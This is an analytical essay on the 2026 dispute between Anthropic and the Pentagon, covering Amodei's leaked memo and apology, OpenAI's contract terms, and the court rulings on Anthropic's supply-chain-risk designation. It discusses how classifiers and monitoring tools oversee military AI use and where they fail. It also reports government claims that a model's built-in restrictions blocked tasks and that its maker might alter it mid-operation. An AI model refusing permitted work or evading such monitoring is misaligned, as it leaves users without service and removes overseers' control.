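| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No change announced |

The original clause gave little protection against the practice that worried Amodei most, the government's purchase of data on Americans. Such purchases are legal, so a promise to follow the law and avoid "unconstrained" monitoring did not clearly stop agencies from analysing the data with OpenAI's models. The new language names purchased data, so the memo became out of date on this point, and Amodei told The Economist that OpenAI may have "improved" its terms. But the revision suggests that his criticism was sound when he made it,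 since OpenAI added protection where he had said it was lacking. OpenAI made the change two days before the memo leaked, after complaints from its own employees and the public.

The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that lawyers and OpenAI employees doubted the new wording, because terms such as "intentional" and "deliberate" could still allow surveillance that the government describes as incidental or unintentional. Nolan notes that US law already lets intelligence services process Americans' data that they have collected "incidentally", an exception that some civil liberties groups consider very broad. For example, if an analyst asked a model to search a large purchased dataset for a foreign suspect's contacts, the model might assemble detailed profiles of many Americans, although nobody set out to monitor them.

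The legal meaning of "domestic surveillance" causes a similar difficulty. In *AI #158*, Mowshowitz argues that the government uses the phrase as a term of art that covers much less than ordinary people mean by it, and that OpenAI's deal therefore depends more on trust and technical safeguards than on the contract. Outsiders cannot settle the question by reading the agreement because, as he points out in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the contracts are confidential and only limited details are public. OpenAI says the department "affirmed" that the NSA is excluded, but neither of the two clauses OpenAI quotes contains that exclusion.

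In the memo, Amodei objected that Hegseth could change the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons by himself. That objection still applied on 5 March. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the policy by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence restricting autonomous weapons applies wherever department policy "requires human control" and gives no date. If Hegseth removed that requirement, the Pentagon could argue that the restriction no longer applied. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's claim to have locked in current law "almost certainly false".

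OpenAI's better answer is that it supplies the models only through the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on or near the weapon, which the contract does not allow. Hegseth could not remove that limit by rewriting a policy.

### The state of the talks

Amodei wrote the memo on a day when negotiations had collapsed, but they soon resumed. On the morning of 5 March, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that he was again negotiating with Michael, who had written to him the day before that they were "very close". If Amodei had the resumed talks in mind, his phrase accurately describes the first half of that week.

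Amodei's description of the memo as out of date is less accurate for Thursday evening, when he used it. By then Anthropic had received the letter confirming the designation. Mowshowitz had written earlier that day that the talks had stopped again and that reports of their resumption were stale. Late that night Michael announced that there was no active negotiation. The situation on Thursday evening therefore looked much like Friday's, except that the designation was now formal. The memo was probably most out of date on Wednesday morning, a few hours before the public could read it.

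### What safeguards can do

Nothing that happened in those six days could affect Amodei's argument that a request rarely contains the facts needed to judge whether it crosses a red line. Mowshowitz, who disliked other parts of the memo, considered its technical points "mostly correct and quite good".

Mowshowitz did question Amodei's reason for dismissing human checks, which was that engineers can look at only a small share of queries. He replied that they need not catch every violation. If the department broke the rules often, engineers would eventually notice, and the risk of exposure might be enough to deter it. A classifier could also pick out suspicious queries for them to examine. The objection is reasonable, though Mowshowitz acknowledged that the department could weaken such checks by delaying the engineers' security clearances.

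OpenAI claims considerably more for its safeguards, saying that it will run and update its own classifiers and can thereby "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Amodei's argument applies directly to that claim, because a classifier that screens a query about phone records cannot verify how the government acquired them. The argument does not apply to the cloud-only rule, which works regardless of what information the model has.

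Evidence about Anthropic's own safeguards came out later in court. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the version of Claude the Pentagon used had a monitoring tool that gave each prompt a risk score. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the tool could not block anything. This supports Amodei's low opinion of safeguards in military use, at least in his own company's experience.

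It also partly supports OpenAI's claim that other AI companies had "relied primarily on usage policies" in national security work. The court described Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit". If OpenAI gets to run working classifiers on classified systems, it will have more technical control than Anthropic had.

Amodei's estimate of "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" remains untested. He did not explain how he arrived at the figures, and he was rating a system that OpenAI had not finished designing. On 4 March Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder reports that the two sides had set aside three months to work out the technical details.

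### Altman's honesty on 27 February

The revised contract doesn't affect whether Altman was honest about the first one. His announcement, as quoted by TechYes, named two principles: a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. He wrote that the department agreed with them and that "we put them into our agreement". The text OpenAI released the next day was weaker. It banned only "unconstrained" monitoring and required human control of weapons only where existing rules already did. Anyone who relied on the announcement would have expected firmer limits, so the charge that it was misleading is well supported.

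Amodei's phrase "straight up lies" implies that Altman knew his statement was false. OpenAI's account gives Altman a possible defence. It says the Pentagon made clear that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, in which case a contract for lawful purposes would already exclude it. Amodei thought this reasoning was plainly wrong, because the government can lawfully do much of what he meant by surveillance, but Altman may have accepted it. Altman later admitted to haste and poor communication, but not to deceit. Mowshowitz thought it fair to call the early messaging "spin" and at least reasonable to call it "gaslighting".

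OpenAI's later statements cast more doubt on the memo's claim about Altman's purpose. Amodei wrote that Altman was undercutting public support for Anthropic to make it easier for the administration to punish the company. The day after the memo, OpenAI said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that OpenAI had told officials this. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. LaRossa told a conference on 4 March that OpenAI was working to have the designation removed.

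OpenAI had an obvious interest in appearing generous to a rival whose place it had just taken, so these statements do not prove what Altman wanted that Friday. They are still evidence against the accusation, and Amodei did not have them when he made it. Mowshowitz came to believe that OpenAI had been trying to de-escalate, though he said that on Friday night he too had thought Altman was intentionally undermining Anthropic. Of the charges against Altman, this is the one that "out of date" fits best, if it fits any.

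### The emails and the bulk-data phrase

On 30 June 2026, emails between Amodei and Michael became public in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) describes an argument about the substance of the red lines. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped to engage with Amodei's "revised POV", and Amodei repeated his position. In a 15 January email quoted by the court, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowledge of how "these particular models behave" and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

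Michael found the proposed limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces the opening of a 15 February message in which Amodei told Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language".

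The emails support the memo's claims about "all lawful uses". Amodei told Michael that the phrase was inadequate because US law permits domestic surveillance. He also objected that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". The Next Web dates that objection to the day before Hegseth announced the designation. Amodei had therefore made the memo's main legal point to the Pentagon before OpenAI had a deal for him to criticise.

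They are less useful for checking his most specific claim about the talks, that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about bulk data. The extracts in The Next Web do not contain that offer, though officials may have made it in a call or a meeting. Press accounts of that Friday come closer, describing bulk data on Americans as the remaining obstacle. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown*, citing The New York Times, adds that Michael himself pushed for permission to process it. These reports match the substance of Amodei's account, though not the detail of a single phrase, and Anthropic may have been a source for them.

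If the memo is right, the Pentagon moved in about a day from a draft that Amodei thought removed his red lines to one that kept everything but a single phrase. In an interview the same day, transcribed by The Singju Post, he sounded less impressed, saying the Pentagon had not agreed to Anthropic's exceptions "in any meaningful way". The two statements are compatible if deleting the phrase would have removed most of the protection, as he evidently believed. But he told his staff in the memo how close the two sides had come, and he left that out of the interview.

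Amodei also denied in the memo that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic the terms OpenAI received. OpenAI could not contradict him, since Altman said that weekend that he did not know the details of Anthropic's contract. Mowshowitz believed Amodei, but suspected that Anthropic could have had OpenAI's entire contract if it had asked. Anthropic had no reason to ask, because it considered that contract inadequate.

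### Donations, motives and later contracts

The claim about donations holds up best. Tangermann confirms the gifts from Brockman and Altman and dates Altman's to late 2024. The memo's phrase "OpenAI/Greg" blurs the fact that the donors were OpenAI's executives rather than the company, but it was still true on 5 March that both men had donated.

Amodei then inferred that the absence of such gifts was among the "real reasons" for the administration's hostility. The emails weaken this as an explanation of the contract dispute, because they show that the two sides seriously disagreed over terms for months. Hegseth's order of 9 January weakens it further. The order covered every AI supplier, so the Pentagon did not need a grudge against Anthropic to ask it for the same term. Lawfare, a site on national security law, traces the conflict with Anthropic's existing limits to that policy.

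The designation is harder to explain this way, since the Pentagon could have ended the contract instead. Amodei had stronger grounds for saying that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The court later agreed, though it attributed the motive to the company's public criticism of the government. The emails cannot rule out that donations and praise also mattered, because officials were unlikely to tell Amodei in writing that he should have given money to Trump.

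Amodei did not list every possible motive. The Next Web, citing The Guardian and ProPublica, reports that Michael held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. That is a conflict of interest, but it does not prove that the stock influenced him. Mowshowitz thought Amodei had neglected the personal friction between the two sides and the Pentagon's impression that Anthropic was trying to tell it what to do. He also faulted Amodei for treating the White House and the Pentagon as one opponent. Mowshowitz believed the White House had been trying to limit the damage on 27 February, and that Hegseth had gone beyond what Trump ordered.

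Robo Rhythms' *Amodei's Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake* argues that the agreements the Pentagon made with AI companies on 1 May "confirmed everything the memo predicted", but contracts signed in May do not show what Altman intended in February or how well a classifier works. The full texts do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what protection the companies obtained. If the contracts allow any lawful use, they carry out an order Hegseth issued seven weeks before Amodei wrote the memo. The contracts would then support Amodei's warning about how broad the Pentagon's terms were, but make it harder to argue that the Pentagon insisted on those terms because it disliked Anthropic.

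## The interview with The Economist

Amodei apologised again in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. According to Geo News' *Anthropic CEO apologizes after Pentagon labels AI lab 'supply-chain risk'*, the magazine planned to broadcast the interview at 6 p.m. GMT on Friday 6 March, the day after the post. He gave much the same explanation as in the post, but his apology was broader.

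### What he said about the memo

"I want to completely apologize for this memo," Amodei said, as quoted in The Times of India's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei seems to have taken 6 days to realise*. In the post, he had apologised for the memo but then limited the apology to its tone. Taken at face value, "completely" means he regretted the whole memo, including its technical argument and its claims about donations.

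That is still not a retraction, because someone can be wrong to send a message even if everything in it is true. A chief executive negotiating with the government has reason to regret telling more than 2,000 people that the president expects "dictator-style praise", even if the claim is accurate. The spoken apology therefore covers more of the memo than the written one, but it doesn't withdraw any more of the memo's claims.

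Amodei also told The Economist that the memo was not a very "considered or refined" version of his thinking, NDTV reports. The words outside the quotation marks may be NDTV's paraphrase. If they are accurate, this disavowal is slightly weaker than the one in the post, where he said that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views", because it implies that the memo did express his thinking in an unrefined form. He might refine a claim without changing its substance. For example, he could have replaced "straight up lies" with a statement that Altman had announced firmer limits than the contract contained, which would drop the charge of deliberate lying but keep most of the criticism.

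Some reports suggest that he conceded more. NDTV's opening sentence says he apologised for "how he handled negotiations with the Pentagon" as well as for the memo. That would have been a significant reversal, because a week earlier he had blamed the department for the entire timetable of the talks. But every remark about an apology that NDTV quotes concerns the memo, so the sentence is probably a loose summary. The headline in The Times of India quotes him as saying "I am very sorry that …", but the article never completes the sentence. The American Bazaar says he told "reporters" that the memo was out of date, which sounds like a further spoken apology, but the quotation joins two sentences from the post almost word for word.

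He came closest to withdrawing something when he spoke about OpenAI. He said that it may have "improved" the terms of its contract, and NDTV reports that he also hoped the two companies could find common ground. The first remark updates his criticism without retracting it, because it implies that the earlier terms were worse. The second is harder to reconcile with the memo, in which he had called OpenAI's messaging "an example of who they really are", a view that gave him little reason to expect common ground. Apparently, either his opinion of the company had softened or he had decided to sound more conciliatory.

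Amodei may have repeated some of the criticism even while apologising. In the post, he had mentioned that OpenAI itself later called its deal confusing. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon* (2026), which summarises a technology talk show's discussion of the interview, reports that he recalled the other company later describing the deal as "opportunistic". That was close to Altman's own word and harsher than "confusing". By the same account, Amodei did not name OpenAI when he discussed the deal and referred only to another provider of AI models. None of these reports mentions an apology to Altman or to the employees he had called gullible.

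### Whether he would apologise to Trump

The post had not made clear whom Amodei was apologising to. When asked in the interview whether he would apologise to Trump, he answered, "I've apologised to the people that I'm talking to", and added that he was "happy to speak to others within the administration as well". He had not mentioned these private apologies in the post. TBPN Digest says he made them to his contacts at the Pentagon. The reports do not name anyone, but the obvious candidate is Emil Michael, with whom Amodei had been negotiating.

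Amodei did not say yes or no. He had apologised to lower-ranking officials and offered to speak to others, but he did not offer to apologise to them. The passages that these outlets quote contain no direct apology to Trump, the person he had most plainly insulted. A flat refusal would have restarted the quarrel, while a public apology to Trump for the remark about praise might have looked like the flattery that Amodei had accused Altman of.

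The Times of India quotes the answer slightly differently, as "the people that I talked to within the government". In NDTV's version Amodei is still talking to officials, while in this one the conversations may be over. The tense could matter because Michael announced late on 5 March that no negotiation was active, but two second-hand versions of a spoken sentence can't show whether he and Amodei were still in contact.

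Amodei had answered a similar question a week earlier without apologizing. On 27 February, Jo Ling Kent of CBS News asked him what he would say if he had a moment with the president that night. According to The Singju Post's transcript (2026), he replied that "we are patriotic Americans" and that Anthropic had used its First Amendment right to disagree with the government. He called such disagreement "the most American thing in the world".

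### "Disorienting" and the claim of a first interview

Reports differ on what Amodei called "disorienting". NDTV applies the word to the crisis in general, and Geo News to "the whole episode" that ended in the blacklisting. The Times of India and TBPN Digest connect it to Friday 27 February. He more likely meant that Friday, because both of these outlets place the word next to Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the OpenAI deal, three events that Amodei also lists in the written apology before calling it "a difficult day for the company". But the longer phrase that The Times of India quotes, "the most disorienting time", could describe a day or several months.

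The excuse is better if Amodei meant the Friday, which would explain why he wrote so differently that night from how he usually wrote. The crisis as a whole would explain much less, because he had written a calm and carefully argued refusal in the middle of it, on 26 February.

Geo News also wrongly calls the interview Amodei's first appearance on camera since the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic "last week". CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* shows that he spoke to Kent hours after Hegseth's announcement that Friday. NDTV says it was his first interview after the Pentagon "labelled" the company a supply-chain risk, which can be true if the label dates from the formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March. The memo leaked the same day, so of the two interviewers, only Minton Beddoes could ask him about it.

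### Two accounts from the same day

Amodei gave the CBS interview and wrote the memo within hours of each other, though it is unclear which came first. When Kent asked whether ideology had driven the government's decision, Amodei said, "I can't speak for what other parties are doing." But he told his staff that he knew the "real reasons" for the administration's dislike of Anthropic, and he listed them.

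He also told Kent that Anthropic had been "studiously evenhanded". As an example, he said he had met Trump at an event in Pennsylvania about energy supplies for AI and told him he agreed with many aspects of what the president was doing. He gave this friendly account of their relations on the same day he wrote the memo's line about "dictator-style praise". The two statements don't contradict each other, since agreeing with part of someone's programme is not flattery.

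The contrast weakens the excuse that the day's events had overwhelmed him, because he was composed enough for a long television interview that included questions about whether his company would survive. Preparation probably accounts for some of the difference, since executives rehearse for television but rarely for messages to colleagues. According to TBPN Digest, Amodei made a related point to The Economist, describing the memo as an unpolished Slack message in the informal style he uses with employees.

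That defence explains the rough wording, but it also gives readers a reason to think he meant what he wrote. Fortune reports that every two weeks he speaks to the company for an hour with a three- or four-page document, in a meeting known as a "Dario Vision Quest". He also answers employees' questions on his own Slack channel and avoids what he calls "corpo speak". Fortune calls "extreme sincerity" a key part of this approach. Employees who were used to it would have expected a message from him to be honest as well as blunt.

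The CBS interview offers some evidence of Amodei's considered view. He called the designation punitive because it interfered with other companies' use of Claude, but he did not say why the administration would want to punish Anthropic. If that was his considered view, his disavowal most plausibly covers the memo's explanations based on donations and praise. He has not confirmed this, and he may have judged those explanations too dangerous to repeat on television.

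Siegler, in *When Knees Buckle, then Bend, then Break*, found the Economist clip painful to watch and called the change in Amodei "stark". But Siegler was comparing a private message with a public interview. Amodei had been restrained on camera from the start, and the main difference between his two interviews was that in the second he was apologising for a leaked memo.

### The lawsuit and the "chilling" effect

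Despite his apology, Amodei still opposed the designation. He told The Economist that Anthropic was doing "everything we can to de-escalate" but would challenge the designation in court to avoid a "chilling" effect on its business.

Even if the designation was as narrow as Anthropic argued, it could have a chilling effect, in which a cautious military contractor stops using Claude altogether, even for work the designation does not forbid. Suppose an engineering firm earns a small part of its income from the Pentagon. To keep Claude out of one project and allow it everywhere else, the firm would have to write rules and train staff, and it could lose its contract over a mistake. Switching the whole firm to a rival model might be cheaper, and Anthropic would then lose business that the designation did not cover.

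Amodei had sounded more confident on CBS, where he told Kent that the impact of the designation was "fairly small" and that Anthropic was "going to be fine". He said Hegseth's post had exaggerated the legal effect to spread "fear, uncertainty, and doubt", and that "we won't let that succeed". The two interviews are consistent if the CBS estimate concerns direct losses and the Economist estimate concerns frightened customers. Amodei was still in an awkward position. To keep customers, he had to persuade them that the designation hardly affected them, while suing partly because it might drive them away.

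A lawsuit could help with this in a way an apology could not. Customers had only Anthropic's word and their own lawyers' advice that the designation was narrow, and a judge's ruling would carry much more weight.

Amodei could try to calm the dispute and still sue the Pentagon, because apologising for his own conduct did not require him to concede anything about the government's. A full retraction would have been riskier. If he had said that he was wrong to think the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, government lawyers could have quoted him against any claim of retaliation. He apologised for the memo as a whole without withdrawing any of its claims, which suited a company that was about to go to court, though it is not known whether legal advice shaped his wording.

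### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The quarrel stemmed from a disagreement about who controls a powerful new technology, and Amodei had explained his position at length to CBS. Kent asked why Americans should trust the head of a private company with such decisions rather than their government. Amodei first replied that a company may choose what it sells, just as the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

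His second answer was that Anthropic understands its own product. He said that a model "has a personality" and does some things reliably but not others, and that its maker is a good judge of which things it does reliably. Kent objected that Boeing builds military aircraft without telling the armed forces how to use them. Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft, which have existed for a long time, whereas the computation that goes into AI models doubles every four months.

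The argument from expertise works better for weapons than for surveillance. Amodei worried that AI would do mass surveillance well, so a developer's knowledge of what its model does badly is not relevant. On surveillance he argued instead that the law had fallen behind, and he accepted that correcting it was a job for elected politicians. "I think Congress needs to act here," he told Kent. He said it was "not tenable" in the long term for a company and the Pentagon to settle such questions between themselves, but that someone had to "draw a line in the sand" until Congress acted.

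Kent objected that if AI keeps advancing so quickly, Congress may never catch up, and a temporary limit set by a company could last indefinitely. Amodei answered that "there's only catching up once", because the problems are few and Anthropic had identified just two. This is one of his weaker replies, because he had just argued that the technology was changing faster than any before it, and he gave no reason to think that later models wouldn't raise new problems.

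He had a second objection to autonomous weapons, which better technology would not remove. He said that military accountability assumes human soldiers will use their own judgment. He asked Kent to imagine 10 million drones under the control of one person or a small group, and said the country needed to discuss "who is holding the button and who can say no". More reliable drones would increase that concentration of power. The memo's objection to Hegseth's sole control over weapons policy reflects the same concern, so on this subject, at least, what he told his staff was close to what he said on national television.

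## Whether the leak led to the designation

The Information published the memo on Wednesday 4 March, and Anthropic received the letter confirming its designation that evening. Readers could easily infer from the timing that Amodei's memo led to the designation.

That conclusion mixes three claims: that the leak caused the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic, that it made officials send the letter sooner, and that it ended the contract talks between Amodei and Emil Michael. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, the Pentagon could have decided on the designation days before the leak and still given up on a deal because of the memo.

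### What reporters heard at the time

The most direct reporting comes from Semafor. Two days after the leak, Albergotti wrote there, citing "people familiar", that the memo had "egged [the administration] on" to follow through with its threats to designate the company. Before the leak, according to people involved in the discussions, the White House had been working on a way to de-escalate so that the military could keep using Claude.

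Albergotti does not say whether his sources worked for the government. If they did, they had a reason to blame Amodei, since the Pentagon looks less arbitrary if he provoked it. But the story carried a legal risk for the government, because an official who admits punishing a company over an insulting message comes close to admitting that he punished it for speech. The wording is also consistent with an earlier decision. Officials can only follow through on a threat they have already made, and Hegseth had announced the designation five days before the leak.

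An official told Axios that the memo could wreck a settlement. This was a prediction about the talks, not an explanation of the designation. The Information soon went further and said in a sub-headline that the memo had "derailed talks with the Pentagon". It had broken the story, so it may have been inclined to think the memo important. It also reported that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic "on Wednesday", the day the letter arrived.

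Michael gave a different reason in public. On the All-In podcast on Friday 6 March, in remarks that Albergotti quotes, he objected to a "policy bias" in Claude, which he attributed to Anthropic's culture, staff and constitution (the document of principles the company uses to train the model). He said Boeing could use Claude to build commercial jets but not fighter jets, because he did not trust what the model might produce. He did not mention the memo in those remarks.

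### What the Pentagon had signed before the leak

Court filings later showed that by 4 March the Pentagon had already finished its risk memorandum, which Michael completed on Monday 2 March. The four-page document contains the department's entire written rationale, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Michael argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations. By his account, Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and then demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He also wrote that it had used the talks for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and that its leadership had questioned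 the use of Claude during active military operations.

Michael's phrase about the press was a complaint about what Amodei and others at Anthropic had already said in public. He could not have meant Amodei's memo, because he wrote the phrase two days before The Information published the memo.

Two senior officials, one of them the department's Chief Information Officer, attached the risk memorandum to a joint recommendation. Hegseth made the determination on Tuesday 3 March and wrote to several congressional committees about it. His letter to Anthropic, dated the same day, made the exclusion immediate and gave the company thirty days to appeal.

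On the morning of 4 March, before Anthropic had received that letter, Michael emailed Amodei and thanked him for sending his last draft so quickly. He apparently attached new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He hoped the wording would work because he was "running out of time". Judge Rita F. Lin, who decided the California case, found this email "difficult to square" with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as a hostile company that posed an unacceptable risk.

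The memo probably appeared a few hours after the email. Its exact publication time does not seem to be public, but thezvi counted roughly 30 hours between the memo and Amodei's post on Thursday evening, which would put publication around midday or early afternoon on Wednesday. The letter reached Anthropic at 8:48 p.m. Eastern time.

Reporters therefore learned of the leak before the designation. They could not see the determination, because the Pentagon did not disclose it to Anthropic until after the company sued. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its appeal brief that it received the determination for the parallel designation, also dated 3 March, on 19 March. By then, the press had been linking the leak to the designation for nearly two weeks.

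### How the memo entered the lawsuits

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two statutes, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in Clearinghouse's online archive of court cases. In California, Anthropic challenged the designation made under section 3252, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February. It challenged the designation made under 41 USC 4713 in the federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that may review such decisions.

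In a 17 March declaration to the court in the California case, Michael cited The Information's article about the memo. The government also included the article in the administrative record, the file meant to show the basis for an agency's decision.

By then Michael was adding detail to several points in his four pages. In the same declaration, he explained that Anthropic's questioning of a military operation was a comment by an unnamed executive to a software supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, citing media reports in the court record. Lin treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use of Claude before the government acted against Anthropic.

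In her order of 27 August, Lin found that the determination does not refer to the memo, and that nothing in the record suggests the government or the public knew of the memo when Hegseth made the determination. The government's index to the record dates the article to 4 March, a day after the determination.

The finding about knowledge describes the evidence, so it does not rule out that an official had seen the memo. One of its recipients could have shown it to someone in the government before it reached a reporter. But although the government relied on the memo in court, it produced nothing to suggest that any official had read it by 3 March.

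### Why a later reason counts for little

Anthropic claimed that the government had retaliated against it for speech that the First Amendment protects. Under the test Lin applied, the company had to show three things:

- It engaged in constitutionally protected activity.
- The government's actions would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing that activity.
- The protected activity was "a substantial motivating factor" in what the government did.

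Once a company has shown all this, the government must prove that it would have taken the same action even if it had not wanted to retaliate, not just that it could have.

The memo could not help the government much under this test. Officials had not read it when they acted, so it cannot have motivated them. What the Pentagon learned on 4 March might have given it grounds for a later designation, but it doesn't show that Hegseth would have made the same determination on 3 March if Anthropic had never criticised the government.

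The memo would have been awkward to use in defence of the designation even if officials had read it in time, because part of it attacked the administration. An official who cited it as grounds for distrust would have been citing more criticism of the government.

Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the officials' words. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had complained in the risk memorandum about the company's public statements. The government had also announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public refusal, before completing the formal process.

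The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised the company. The government could cite only one email from the negotiations in which Michael raised the subject of trust, and in it he asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

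Lin also relied on government lawyers' written statement that they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If that was the concern, she reasoned, Anthropic could not have avoided the sanctions simply by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on its free speech claim and most of its other claims, and set the designation aside. The government's appeal of her earlier temporary order, issued on 26 March, was still pending in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

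### The ruling for the government in Washington

Anthropic lost the parallel case. In April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, although it acknowledged that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

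The wording of the second statute helped the government. Section 3252 covers only what "an adversary" might do, while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this definition does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

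Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude. Katsas answered that the company shapes the model's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. He added that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby terms in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deception. On that reading, it does not cover a supplier that openly enforces the limits in its contract.

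Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated the advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025, had kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he refused the contract term.

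Katsas ended his timeline with the determination of 3 March. He did not mention the memo or the apology in that part of the opinion, where evidence about the government's motives mattered most. Henderson did not reach the First Amendment question, as Reason notes, and her reading of "manipulate" does not depend on either document.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

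### The decision to designate

The leak did not cause the decision to designate Anthropic. Hegseth announced the decision on 27 February, and Amodei said he wrote the memo within hours of that announcement and partly because of it. The determination followed on 3 March, a day before the memo was published. Lin thought the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas thought it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Both reasons existed before the memo became public.

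These dates come from the government's own papers, but officials probably did not finish the papers after the leak and backdate them, because the papers do not cite the memo. Michael thought the memo useful enough to cite in court 13 days after it leaked. If he or Hegseth had still been working on the papers after the leak, they would probably have cited it there too.

The leak may still have made Hegseth less willing to reverse his decision. He had a formal opportunity to do so in the parallel case. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. By then the memo and the apology had been public for three months. But Anthropic had also taken him to court and won a temporary order against him, so his refusal is weak evidence about the memo's effect.

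### The timing of the letter

The leak may have hastened the letter. Hegseth's letter was dated 3 March but reached Anthropic the following evening, and because the Pentagon sent it by email, postal delay can't explain the gap. Officials may have been holding it back while Michael tried to close a deal, and the memo may have led them to stop waiting. That would fit what Albergotti's sources said about the administration's anger.

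Paperwork could also explain the delay. The Pentagon was issuing two designations under two statutes and notifying Congress, which could take more than a day. Michael's remark that he was "running out of time" suggests he was already working to a deadline on Wednesday morning, before the memo appeared. If that deadline was for delivering the letter, the leak may not have changed anything.

The dates cannot establish whether the leak led to the designation. They show when officials completed the letter, but not when they had planned to send it or whether they would have abandoned it in return for a signed contract. An internal message about when to send the letter might settle the question, but none appears to be public.

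After the leak, on 5 March according to Lin's order, the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer also told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Trump and Hegseth had both set a six-month limit in their posts of 27 February, so that deadline did not come from the memo either.

### The end of the talks

The claim that the leak ended the talks is the most plausible of the three. On Wednesday morning Michael thought an agreement was very close, but late on Thursday he denied that any negotiation was active. The determination alone does not explain this change, because Hegseth had already made it when Michael sent his optimistic email. Michael had written the case for the designation, so he presumably knew it was coming.

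Between the email and Michael's denial, the memo leaked and Anthropic learned that the designation was official. Either event could have ended the talks. Michael may have refused to keep dealing with someone who had accused his department of lying, or Anthropic may have been unwilling to sign a contract with a department that had just declared it a security risk. The two events came within hours of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

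Michael may also have been too optimistic, since a nearly finished draft could still lack the term that mattered. By Amodei's account, the two sides were only one phrase apart on 27 February, and those talks failed without any leak. The email does not show that Amodei would have accepted Michael's new wording.

The leak therefore probably helped to end the talks, but it is much less certain that Anthropic would otherwise have reached an agreement. An agreement might not have prevented the designation either. Lin thought that the government had been pursuing a contract and a punishment at the same time, and that it might well have "quietly made a deal" after making a public example of Anthropic.

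## What followed the apology, and whether it was a mistake

The apology did not restart the contract talks or lift the designation. Over the next seven months the White House warmed to Anthropic, turned against it and warmed to it again, but the reasons officials gave reporters had little to do with the memo. Defenders of the apology therefore cannot point to visible results.

### The first responses

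Late the same night, Michael wrote on X that he wanted to "end all speculation" and that no negotiation was active, Nolan reports. He did not address the apology, and a senior Pentagon official's statement to Axios did not mention the memo. The official said the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of its product. The department had been making that objection since February, and an apology for tone could not address it.

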